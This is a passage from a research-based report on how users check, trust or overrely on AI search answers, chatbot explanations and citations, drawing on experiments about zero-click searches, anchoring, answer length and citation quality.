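Readers may also be more willing to open cited sources elsewhere. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment with 37,561 people who searched The Washington Post's website in the autumn of 2024. Some saw only the usual results, while others also saw an AI answer above them, citing up to five of the newspaper's articles. With the AI answer, the share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result was 21 percentage points lower, but the share followed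 by a click on a cited article was 14 points higher, which made up for two thirds of the lost clicks. People who search a newspaper's website probably want to read its articles, so Google's users might not respond in the same way.

### Zero-click searches in 2026

SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) estimates that 68% of US Google searches between January and April 2026 ended without a click. SparkToro, which sells audience research, used browsing data from the analytics firm Similarweb and assumed that two thirds of searches were on mobile devices. The estimate excludes Google's mobile app, where SparkToro thinks the rate is probably higher. It also counts visits to Google services such as Maps or YouTube as clicks, so the share of searches that didn't lead to an outside website must be higher than 68%.

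The size of the increase is less certain. SparkToro now gives the 2024 rate as 60.45%, but *Explaining zero-click search* (Rijo, 2026) reports 58.5% from the company's original 2024 study. The data for each year also came from a different group of users.

Part of the increase came from people who searched again, which SparkToro counts as a zero-click outcome. The share of searches followed by another search rose by 7.2 percentage points between 2024 and 2026. Some of these people may have been checking what they had just read, and others may have found nothing useful.

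Other estimates are lower. In *What 13 Billion Google Searches Reveal About Zero-Click Behavior*, Dombrowski (2026) puts the zero-click rate at nearly half and stresses that it varies greatly by device and kind of query. Rijo found published estimates ranging from 22% to 68% and attributes much of the spread to differing definitions. None of these totals measures the effect of AI Overviews. SparkToro's estimate was already 49% in 2019, five years before Google introduced them.

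### Google's reply about click quality

Google dismissed the Pew study as relying on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reports. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, responded more fully in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025), writing that total clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the past year. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits from which the user does not quickly return. The Pixel Envy blog post *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* objected that Google had not explained what "relatively stable" meant.

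Total clicks could hold steady while clicks per search fall, if people search more. In the experiment, people averaged 0.52 clicks per search with Google as usual and 0.64 with AI Overviews hidden. The group with Google as usual would have had to search about 23% more to make up the difference (0.64 ÷ 0.52 = 1.23). Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in how often the groups searched. But two weeks is too short to detect a gradual change in habits, and the experiment included only existing users, not people who start using Google because of its AI features.

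Reid has also argued that the lost clicks were of little value. She said in an April 2026 interview that AI mostly cuts "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, takes a quick fact and leaves (described in Search Engine Land, *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*).

Agarwal and Sen tested in their revised paper whether AI Overviews mainly prevent brief visits. If they did, hiding them should have increased the proportion of brief visits. Search Engine Journal reports that about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds whether the overviews were shown or hidden, and that about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page. The total time people spent on the websites did not differ significantly either.

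Per 100 searches, people made 37 clicks with AI Overviews and 62 without them. About 7 of the 37 visits ended within ten seconds. If Reid's explanation covered all the lost clicks, the 25 additional visits without AI Overviews would have been that short too, bringing the total to roughly 32 short visits out of 62, or about half. The observed proportion without AI Overviews was still about 18%.

This is strong evidence that most of the lost visits were not ten-second bounces. But a person can spend 40 seconds finding a single fact, and Reid might still call that a bounce. Sen told Seufert that Google may be measuring something else, or looking at groups of users that the experiment was too small to study. Google has not published the data that would show which explanation is right.

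### What a lost click means for checking

Some zero-click searches are successful because the results page has already met the user's need. Search researchers call this good abandonment. Google made a related argument in 2020, when it told a US House committee that a search without a click does not mean Google kept the user on its own properties.

Counting zero-click searches can't show how common overreliance on AI Overviews is, even if a survey finds that the users were happy, because a satisfied user may have a wrong answer. Suppose two people look up the year a museum opened, and the AI Overview gives one of them the correct year and the other the wrong year. Both may be satisfied and leave without clicking, and a browsing log would record them identically, although only the second has overrelied on the AI Overview.

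The fall from 0.61 to 0.38 clicks per search also includes many visits whose purpose was to get an answer, not to check one. When there is no AI Overview, a person who wants to know the museum's opening date opens a web page to find it, and there is no AI answer to check. Opening the same page when an AI Overview is present could be a check, but the experiment can't show how many of the remaining clicks were.

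Still, people can come across a contradiction without looking for one. A reader who opens the Wikipedia article on the museum may notice the two conflicting years, but one who stops at the AI Overview sees only 1987 and has no particular reason to doubt it.

A brief visit can also be useful. A reader could catch the error about Yo-Yo Ma within seconds of opening the cited website, but if they then went straight back to Google, the visit would not count as a quality click under Reid's definition.

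## How seeing the AI answer first changes judgment

Suppose two people open the Wikipedia article on the Marley museum, which gives both 1986 and 1987 as the opening year. One has just read 1987 in an AI Overview, and the other has seen no AI answer. The second person has to choose between the years or find another source. The first already has 1987 in mind, and may take the article as support for it and dismiss 1986 as a mistake.

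Anchoring is the tendency of the first information people see to pull their later judgments toward it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in a 1974 paper on mental shortcuts. Primacy is a related effect in which people remember best what they saw first, and so rely on it more when they decide. Anchoring could sway the first reader while both years are still on the screen, and primacy could matter a week later if they remember 1987 but not that the article also gave 1986.

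Both effects can make a check less useful by lowering d, the chance in the cost-benefit inequality that a check would find the error. In the museum example, d falls from one third to one sixth if half the readers who open the Wikipedia article still settle on 1987. The expected benefit of checking then drops from 18 seconds to 9 for the casual reader and from 216 to 108 for the guidebook writer. The writer should still spend the 60 seconds checking, but would miss the error five times out of six.

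### AI answers at the top and in the middle of the page

Researchers were studying the influence of answers shown above search results before language models wrote those answers. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to choose between two candidates from Australia's 2010 election. Most participants knew almost nothing about either candidate. In one experiment, 421 participants had up to 15 minutes to read search results slanted towards one candidate. Some also saw an answer box that called the same candidate "the better candidate". Across two experiments, answer boxes shifted voting preferences by as much as 38.6% and could also reduce clicks and search time. The box was always at the top, so the experiments didn't test how much its position mattered.

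In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) also varied the AI answer's position. They showed 2,004 US adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, with four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. One group saw only these results. The others also saw an AI answer of about 100 words, at the top or middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. GPT-4o had written it from the headlines and snippets on the same page, so it contained no new information.

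Participants then rated the subject on six-point scales such as harmful to beneficial. Higher averages mean a more favourable attitude:

| Emphasis of the AI answer | No AI answer | AI answer in the middle | AI answer at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3.43 | 3.74 | 3.89 |
| Harms | 3.43 | 3.17 | 2.92 |

Averaged over the two positions, an AI answer moved attitudes by nearly 0.4 points in the direction it favoured. About 57% of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw an answer about benefits would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person who saw no AI answer. If the answer had no effect, this figure would be 50%.

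The difference between the top and middle groups was smaller, at 0.15 points for benefits and 0.25 for harms. The same comparison between a person from the top group and one from the middle group gives about 53% for benefits and 55% for harms. The presence of an AI answer accounted for about 5% of the variation left over by the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.052), and its placement accounted for less than half a percent (0.004). The placement effect was statistically significant when the researchers tested benefits and harms together, but not for benefits alone.

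Placement looks more important when measured as a share of the AI answer's total effect. Compared with no AI answer, an answer at the top of the page raised attitudes by 0.46 points when it covered benefits and lowered them by 0.51 when it covered harms. The shift was smaller when the answer was in the middle of the page, by about a third for benefits and by half for harms.

The AI answer's presence also shifted what people intended to do, such as drink raw milk, and which policies they supported, such as restricting its sale. Answers about harms produced most of these shifts. Placement made no significant difference to either outcome, and Xu, Dash and colleagues suggest that position may matter less when people consider more consequential questions. But the study may have been too small to detect a difference. The gaps in intentions between top and middle placement were 0.12 and 0.17 points,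 not much smaller than those for attitudes, and the researchers measured intentions with one question rather than an average of three.

Anchoring also may not have caused the placement effect, since people may just be more likely to read an answer at the top. Among participants who saw an answer about benefits, 78% said they had noticed and read it when it was at the top, compared with 72% when it was in the middle. For harms, the figures were 77% and 75%. These differences are too small to explain most of the placement effect, although people may also have read the middle answer less carefully.

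Among people who had noticed and read the AI answer, placement made no significant difference to how trustworthy or useful they found it. This suggests that they didn't treat the top position as an endorsement, which is another possible explanation, because they would then have trusted the answer more when it was at the top. Position may therefore influence people without changing their opinion of the answer itself.

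Participants could have noticed that the AI answer was one-sided, because four of the twelve results on the same page contradicted it, but their attitudes still shifted. However, they couldn't click on any result, so the experiment shows how they responded to conflicting headlines and snippets, not to full articles. Most AI Overviews are probably also less one-sided than the ones in the experiment. The experiment measured attitudes, not how many errors people caught.

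### Product reviews before or after an AI summary

On Amazon, a short AI summary of customer reviews appears before the reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this order affects how people rate products. They asked 278 US adults to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first saw Amazon's description of each product. Half then read the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after each step.

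The researchers rewrote summaries from Amazon so that each had a positive and a negative version about the same features. For example, the camera's autofocus was fast in one version and slow in the other. The reviews were either all favourable or all unfavourable, so they sometimes agreed with the summary and sometimes conflicted with it.

The researchers measured a source's influence as the change in rating just after it appeared, counted as positive if the rating moved in the direction of the source. For a person with an average prior rating, their regression estimates the AI summary's influence on attitudes as:

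**shift towards the summary = 0.387 − 0.232 × V + 0.503 × F − 0.362 × V × F**

V is 1 for a positive summary and −1 for a negative one. F is 1 if the person saw the summary before the reviews and 0 if they saw it after them. For a negative summary seen first, the estimate is 0.387 + 0.232 + 0.503 + 0.362, or 1.48 points. The other combinations work the same way:

| AI summary | Seen after the reviews | Seen before the reviews |
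|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.62 | 1.48 |
| Positive | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Average of the two | 0.39 | 0.89 |

On average, the summary had more than twice as much influence when people saw it first. Nearly all of the difference came from negative summaries, whose influence rose by 0.87 points when they came first, compared with only 0.14 for positive ones. People may give more weight to bad news about a product. Amazon's description may also have given them a fairly good opinion of the product, leaving little room for a positive summary to improve it.

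Agreement between the sources doesn't seem to fully explain why the summary had less influence when it came second. A second source can have less effect if the first has already moved people the same way. For example, someone who has given the camera the lowest rating after four bad reviews can't lower it further after a bad summary. But the same limit should apply to reviews, which had about the same influence in either position. The reviews' influence on attitudes was 0.67 points greater when the sources conflicted than when they agreed, while the summary's was only 0.08 points greater. Participants left their rating unchanged in about 23% of cases after conflicting reviews and 46% after a conflicting summary.

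Wang, Goyal and colleagues conclude that the first source anchors judgment and that only reviews can displace an existing anchor. The first claim is less secure, because their measure doesn't show how much of a shift remains in the final rating. If a negative summary lowers someone's rating by a point and good reviews then raise it by a point, the summary's influence is still counted as one point, even though the rating is back where it started. A stronger test would compare the final ratings of people who saw the same summary and reviews in opposite orders.

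Participants ranked the reviews as by far the most helpful source, and the AI summary about level with Amazon's own description. But in roughly 28% of cases, the summary had changed their rating more than the reviews had, even though they ranked the reviews higher. The reverse was true in only about 5% of cases. The researchers take this as evidence that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries.

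That is plausible, but a review can be helpful without changing someone's rating. A person might lower their rating after a negative summary, then read four bad reviews that explain what went wrong. Those reviews don't change the rating, but the person could reasonably call them more helpful because they gave detailed reasons for it. This analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't planned it in advance.

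The experiment's closest measure of checking was a question about whether participants had all the information they needed. Their answers suggested that they did in about 89% of cases where the sources agreed, compared with 81% where the sources conflicted. People who had seen favourable reviews often wanted unfavourable ones, and vice versa. A visible contradiction may therefore prompt some people to look for more evidence, although participants could not do so here.

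Order also mattered in *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), in which 483 people read a results page and listened to an AI-generated podcast on a debated question, such as whether obesity is a disease. Attitudes changed more among those who heard the podcast first. But the results page also included an AI answer, so neither order let people form a view from ordinary sources alone before they encountered AI content.

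### Research that starts from the AI's answer

None of these experiments let people look for evidence after reading the AI's text. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 UK freelancers to do this for 48 difficult questions each. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, and updated their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. They knew the AI was usually but not always right, and its accuracy was 75%.

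Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. The same was true of those who could earn an extra $15 for almost every question they got right. The research had some value, because their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right. But they got only 73% to 74% of the questions right, and would have scored 75% by accepting every AI answer.

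Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. They suggest that participants may have become more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, someone checking a Lojban translation might look up two words, find that the AI explained both correctly, and then trust its choice of sentence despite a mistake in the grammar.

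The experiment can't establish that reading the AI's answer first caused the problem. Easily found web pages may also mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, in which case research would have made people more confident in the wrong answer anyway. A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without any AI answer and got 73% right. Their scores varied widely, and two did better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. This hints that people lose little by starting without the AI, but the group was tiny and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random. A better test would randomly assign people to see the AI's answer before or after their research.

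### Whether putting sources first would help

Wang, Goyal and colleagues suggest that platforms could show an AI summary after several of the sources it draws on. Their results and those of Xu, Dash and colleagues indicate that this would reduce the summary's influence. But participants in the Amazon experiment had to go through both sources, whereas people online can stop at any point. In Morning Consult's *Americans Can't Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025), one in ten US adults said that they consult only the AI summary when they search and don't scroll further. Chapekis and colleagues also found that people rarely click on the sources an AI Overview cites.

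When readers stop early, the order of the sources determines which ones they see. In the Amazon experiment, everyone who saw a misleading summary first then read reviews that could correct it. A shopper who reads only the summary would miss those reviews, so the experiment may understate how much the order matters.

Putting sources first would give these readers some outside evidence without a click. Stephen Punwasi would have seen the headline about Hulk Hogan's death before the AI Overview's statement that there were no credible reports of it. This helps only if the headline or snippet contains the relevant fact. Someone asking when the Marley museum opened might see three snippets without a date, which would give them no added reason to doubt the AI Overview's answer of 1987.

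Sources can also be wrong, and the one at the top may become the anchor. Four reviews at the top of a product page may be less representative than an accurate summary of four thousand. In the Amazon experiment, summaries had little influence when they came after the reviews, which is a disadvantage if the summary is right and the reviews are misleading. Putting sources first could therefore replace some overreliance on AI answers with underreliance. It would also slow down everyone who only wanted a quick answer, when that answer was correct. The click data are not enough to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile, because Google chose which AI Overviews to place lower on the page.

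Another option is to keep the AI's text near the top but make it less one-sided. In a separate experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people recorded their own answers to difficult questions, a step some designs use to reduce the influence of AI advice, and then discussed the questions with a chatbot. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the AI's preferred answer than the other half and were more often right when the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

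## How length and polish affect scrutiny

Showing people arguments for both possible answers, as Recchia and colleagues did, also gives them more to read. An AI answer can get longer in several ways, and each may affect checking differently. Suppose a chatbot tells someone when the Marley museum opened. It could add other claims, such as who founded the museum and what it displays, which would give the reader more to check. It could explain at length why it chose that date, which might make the date more believable. Or it could put the date in a visitor guide with headings and a table, which would look finished even if the date were wrong.

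### More claims to check

Suppose each claim in an AI answer has a 0.98 probability of being right, independently of the others. Then:

**chance that all n claims are right = 0.98ⁿ**

The time needed for a full check depends on the subject. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used a set of software tools to fact-check data-driven articles. They took 24.3 minutes on average to reach six verdicts, or about four minutes per claim. They weren't checking AI answers, but the figure gives a sense of scale:

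| | 5-claim answer | 50-claim report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that every claim is right | 90% | 36% |
| Average number of wrong claims | 0.1 | 1 |
| Time to check every claim | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Checking the whole report takes ten times as long, but checking any single claim is just as worthwhile as before. If a check always finds the error, spending four minutes on a claim in either text is worthwhile only when acting on a wrong one would waste more than 200 minutes of the reader's time (4 ÷ 0.02). Someone who needs only the museum's opening date can check that claim and ignore the other 49. Length is a bigger problem for someone who needs the whole report to be right.

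Checking a few claims gives little reassurance about the rest. If a reader checks five claims in the report and all five are right, the chance that the whole report is right rises only from 36% to 40%. Yet people may stop after about that many. In *VArify* (2026), participants thought aloud as they checked AI answers about food science, and some accepted an answer after checking only a few entries in a table of evidence. One verified "a couple of strings of information" and decided the answer "looked right". Participants often just searched for words from the answer, particularly when it was long.

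Errors are assumed to be independent, but they may cluster in answers about subjects on which the model is less accurate. If half of all 50-claim reports had no errors and each claim in the other half had a 0.96 probability of being right, the average probability per claim would still be 0.98, but about 56% of reports would be entirely right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96⁵⁰).

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested whether errors clustered in biographies written by GPT-4o. When one claim was wrong, the next was slightly more likely to be wrong too (a correlation of about 0.1), but claims further apart showed no clear link. They measured this relative to each biography's own error rate, so the result can't show whether some biographies had far more errors than others.

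The probability of 0.98 may also be too high for longer texts. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for descriptions of 500 words instead of 100, the share of claims their automated checker could support fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. For biographies, it fell from 94.5% to 90.5%. They concluded that the model mostly uses its most reliable facts first and then has to add less certain ones. At 96.9% per claim, the chance that all 50 claims are right is 21%. The checker agreed with human judges on only 89% of claims, so the decline is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Newer models may also make fewer errors.

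### Which parts of an answer people read

Readers can miss an error because they didn't read that part of the answer. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded how 59 online workers read chatbot answers. They logged mouse position and gaze, which they estimated from webcam images, about ten times a second. For each task, a worker picked a topic from a list of Wikipedia titles, asked at least three questions about it and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. In the dataset's 1,336 tasks, workers either rated one answer at a time or compared two side by side.

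On average, people looked more at the early part of an answer than at the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and then went back over them. They moved through long answers more slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning. Individuals varied widely, and some barely read the answer.

People weren't necessarily losing interest in the longer answers, because Chang and colleagues rescaled all sessions to the same duration. Someone who read at a constant speed would reach the end of a short answer earlier in the session and have more time left to reread it. Ordinary users probably read less than these workers, who had to judge every answer and were excluded if they wrote weak summaries of their conversations.

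Errors may be more common later in an answer. In the GPT-4o biographies, Zhao and colleagues found support for 97% of the claims in the first sentence, 92% in the second and 91% in the rest. Readers who concentrate on the opening would therefore be focusing on the part with the fewest errors. An accurate opening might also lead them to trust what follows, although neither study tested this.

Some interfaces hide the later part of an answer until the user taps "Show more". A wrong claim in the hidden text does no harm if the user never opens it. But the hidden text could include a source or qualification that would have made the user doubt the opening. Direct evidence on this is missing. A good test would show people the same answers in full and in collapsed form, with errors planted in the visible and hidden parts.

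### Longer explanations of the same answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether a longer explanation makes people more confident in an answer (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2025). In the experiment that varied length, 179 people each saw an AI's answers to 40 trivia or multiple-choice questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

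The answers came in three lengths. Some had a long explanation, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and some had a short one of 24 to 34 words. The rest were a single sentence of about nine words that gave only the answer and how sure the AI was. The explanations also varied in how much certainty they expressed, but the researchers balanced this across the three lengths.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones. The data were 25 times more likely if length made a difference than if it made none. People were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and the evidence for this difference was even stronger.

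Despite their extra confidence, participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and there was moderate evidence of no real difference.

Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they may have had little besides length to judge by. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Long explanations might sway experts less.

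Length can be a misleading sign of quality. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers from the language model Mistral tended to be longer than right ones.

Longer explanations lowered q in the cost-benefit inequality, which is the reader's estimate of the chance of error, without making that estimate more accurate. This should make people less willing to check. But Steyvers and colleagues did not measure checking, and they told participants not to look up the trivia answers.

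Several other experiments compared having an explanation with having none:

- In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.
- In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw an AI's explanation relied on its answers more and caught fewer errors than people who had only a PDF to consult.
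- *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

These results are consistent with those of Steyvers and colleagues, but they can't show whether a 100-word explanation has a greater effect than a 30-word one.

### A possible advantage for medium-length answers

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found a different pattern when they counted the errors people caught. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI answers to reasoning questions, seven of which were wrong. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. Their statistical model estimated how often people judged the answers correctly:

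| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Accepted a right answer | 72% | 81% | 80% |

People caught the highest share of errors in medium-length answers and did about equally badly with short and long ones. If longer answers simply made people less critical, people would have done best with short answers.

But the evidence for a best length is weak. The seven wrong answers were spread over three groups, an average of only two or three each, so one unusually easy question could have produced the peak. The 95% intervals for wrong answers are also wide, running from 36% to 71% at medium length and from 17% to 49% for long answers.

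The kind of error matters too. Friedman and colleagues planted each error in the final conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact, so a careful reader could notice the contradiction without outside evidence. A very short answer may have included too little reasoning to make the contradiction obvious. Readers could not catch an error in the museum's date this way if the explanation gave 1987 throughout.

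Friedman and colleagues recommend limiting the length of AI answers unless the user asks for more detail, but they didn't test an interface that does this. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), the length of an explanation did not predict which option people chose, but the explanations were brief and the experiment didn't measure whether people caught errors.

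### Length and checking in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify how people replied to 368,644 chatbot answers in two public collections of conversations. In 28.7% of cases, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

Biswas and Lin then tested how well they could predict these replies. Their model already included the conversation's subject, the chatbot involved and features of the answer's wording. Adding the answer's length, along with whether the text had been cut short for analysis, barely improved the model's score, from 0.615 to 0.621, where 0.5 is chance.

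This doesn't prove that length has no effect. Some chatbots write longer answers than others, so some of the effect of length may appear in the analysis as a difference between chatbots. The analysis also covers only answers that users replied to. Someone who gave up halfway through a long answer and left wouldn't be included, and someone who looked up a claim on another website might appear to have accepted the answer.

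There is therefore no direct evidence that length by itself reduces checking. Researchers could test this by putting the same claim in answers of different lengths and letting people open sources. They could then count how often people checked the claim and how often they caught it when it was wrong.

### Finished documents and programs

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examines 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Compared with other conversations, users in these were:

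- 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts
- 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning by asking it to explain its rationale
- 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context

Users in conversations with artifacts questioned Claude's reasoning less often, even though they were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal and 9.7 points more likely to refine the result over several exchanges. This is surprising because, across the whole sample, conversations with this kind of refinement were 5.6 times as likely to include questions about Claude's reasoning.

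Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished when it looks finished. It also suggests that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an app's interface, or that users may check the result outside the conversation. For example, a user might run a program and see it crash, which the study would not count as a check.

Biswas and Lin also found a difference between kinds of task. They looked at the tenth of longer conversations in which users most often questioned or disputed answers. This group included about 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5% of those that began with a writing task. People may question a draft less because it looks polished, or because it often has no single right answer.

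The Anthropic study is observational, so it can't separate these explanations. Anthropic was also studying its own product and used one of its own models to classify the conversations. To isolate the effect of polish, researchers would have to show people the same text, errors included, both as a plain reply and as a formatted document. Even then, the result might not apply to programs, which people can test by running them.

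### Long research reports

AI research tools can search for hours and produce a long, polished report with many claims. *InterDeepResearch* (2026) notes that most of these tools put everything they find into a single report with citations. Some participants in its study had trouble connecting the results in the report to the research behind them.

According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an agent's report can score well on overall quality even when individual citations can't be verified. Some benchmarks therefore score citation accuracy separately.

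For *Atlas* (2026), Suh, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who gave AI agents tasks lasting from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. At least nine of them typically spent an hour or more making sense of the output. At four minutes per claim, an hour spent entirely on checking would cover 15 claims, less than a third of a 50-claim report.

All 12 also had difficulty working out what the agent had decided and why. Suh and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates why a prompting technique improves accuracy on some tests but not others. The agent narrows the study from six families of models to two and adopts a scoring rule that discards partially correct answers. Every number in the final report could match the agent's data, so a reader who checked each claim against its source would not discover that a different scoring rule might change the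 conclusion.

Making an agent's work easier to inspect may not make people better at judging it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewed what an agent had done, using either a basic interface or one that gave more help navigating the information. Participants liked the extra help, but several still found the amount to verify overwhelming. The richer interface did not meaningfully improve their verdicts, and it made them more confident when they were wrong.

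## Whether citations make people check or only trust

Citations can prompt readers to check an answer or lead them to trust it without checking. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong opening year for the Marley museum and adds three links. One reader might open a link to confirm the year, while another might take the links as a sign that the chatbot has done its research and open none of them.

Warren and colleagues heard both reactions in interviews with eight chatbot users. One valued having "something to click on", and another said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to check from cues that make it seem more authoritative.

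If people use citations to check answers, irrelevant links should make them suspicious, and good links should help them catch wrong answers. If citations mainly reassure people, adding them should raise trust whether or not the links are relevant.

### Answers with random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw no citations, one or five. The citations were small numbers that showed a web address when the cursor was over them. Some people got addresses from a Google search for the text of the answer, while others got addresses left over from earlier participants' questions.

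On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for traits such as age and education, the researchers estimated the effect of citations on trust as:

**change in trust = 0.394 × any citation − 0.268 × random citation**

Each term is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. Relevant citations therefore raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but a gain of 0.13 could easily be chance because each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.09. Their published code also treats a person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

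The 0.27-point gap between relevant and random citations is odd, because the two looked identical until someone moved the cursor over them. People did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Answers with random citations got an average rating of 7.55 when people hovered over the citations, but this happened so rarely that it could have lowered the whole group's average by only about 0.1 points. The rest of the gap may come from chance differences between the people in the two groups. If so, random citations may have been nearly as reassuring as relevant ones.

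People also tended to trust an answer less if they had hovered over its citations. Ding and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. On this view, people hovered because they already had doubts. But participants chose when to hover, so some may have hovered out of curiosity, seen an irrelevant web address, and then lowered their rating. Trust in later answers did not change significantly after a hover, even when the citation was random. This fits the prior-doubt explanation slightly better, although a bad link may have lowered people's trust in that answer without affecting their trust in the chatbot as a whole.

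Hovering also reveals only where a link leads, not whether the page supports the answer, so hovering alone doesn't check the answer. Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 hovered at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one citation. This may be partly because people are more likely to hover by accident when there are five citation numbers.

### Broken and irrelevant links in AI Overviews

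Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults in the spring of 2024. Participants read nine search answers on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The text came from an early version of Google's AI Overviews. One group of 785 saw clickable references, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

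References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. Both effects were statistically significant but small.

To test whether the quality of the references mattered, Li and Aral made a second version of seven answers. In five, they replaced one reference with a broken link, and in the other two, with a link to an irrelevant page. Each person in the reference group saw three of the seven answers in their altered form. Trust was 0.02 points lower with an invalid reference, and the difference was not significant.

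Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid. However, they replaced only one link per answer, so a reader who opened a different one would have found nothing wrong. The test of irrelevant links used just two answers, so its result is too imprecise to rule out that an irrelevant link cancels the entire gain in trust. The text of the answers also stayed the same, so trusting an answer with a broken link did not mean believing something false.

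One answer contained an error that its own citation could have exposed. Google's answer about government policies to fight inflation included raising spending and cutting taxes, which are ways to fight deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in only three of the nine answers, including this one.

People showed no sign of noticing invalid references, as neither the time they spent nor their clicks differed significantly between answers with valid and invalid ones. They did spend about six seconds longer on each answer when it had references, and made 0.33 more clicks. The click count includes every click on the page, even those for entering ratings, so it doesn't show how often people opened a link. People spent longest on the first answer they saw, but an invalid reference there did not significantly reduce their trust.

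Li and Aral also report that people who trusted AI answers more spent less time evaluating them. Each extra point of trust went with 1.14 fewer seconds, so someone who gave an answer the highest possible score would spend about 49 seconds on the page, compared with 55 for someone who gave it the lowest. Trust explained about 0.1% of the variation in time. This is very weak evidence that trust makes people careless, especially since someone who already knows the subject may both trust a correct answer and read it quickly.

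### Sources and wrong answers

Neither of these experiments counted how often people accepted wrong answers. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly, but the researchers didn't tell participants how accurate it was.

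Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The sources were real, relevant to the question and mostly accurate. Participants could open them, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere. They then gave their own answers:

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
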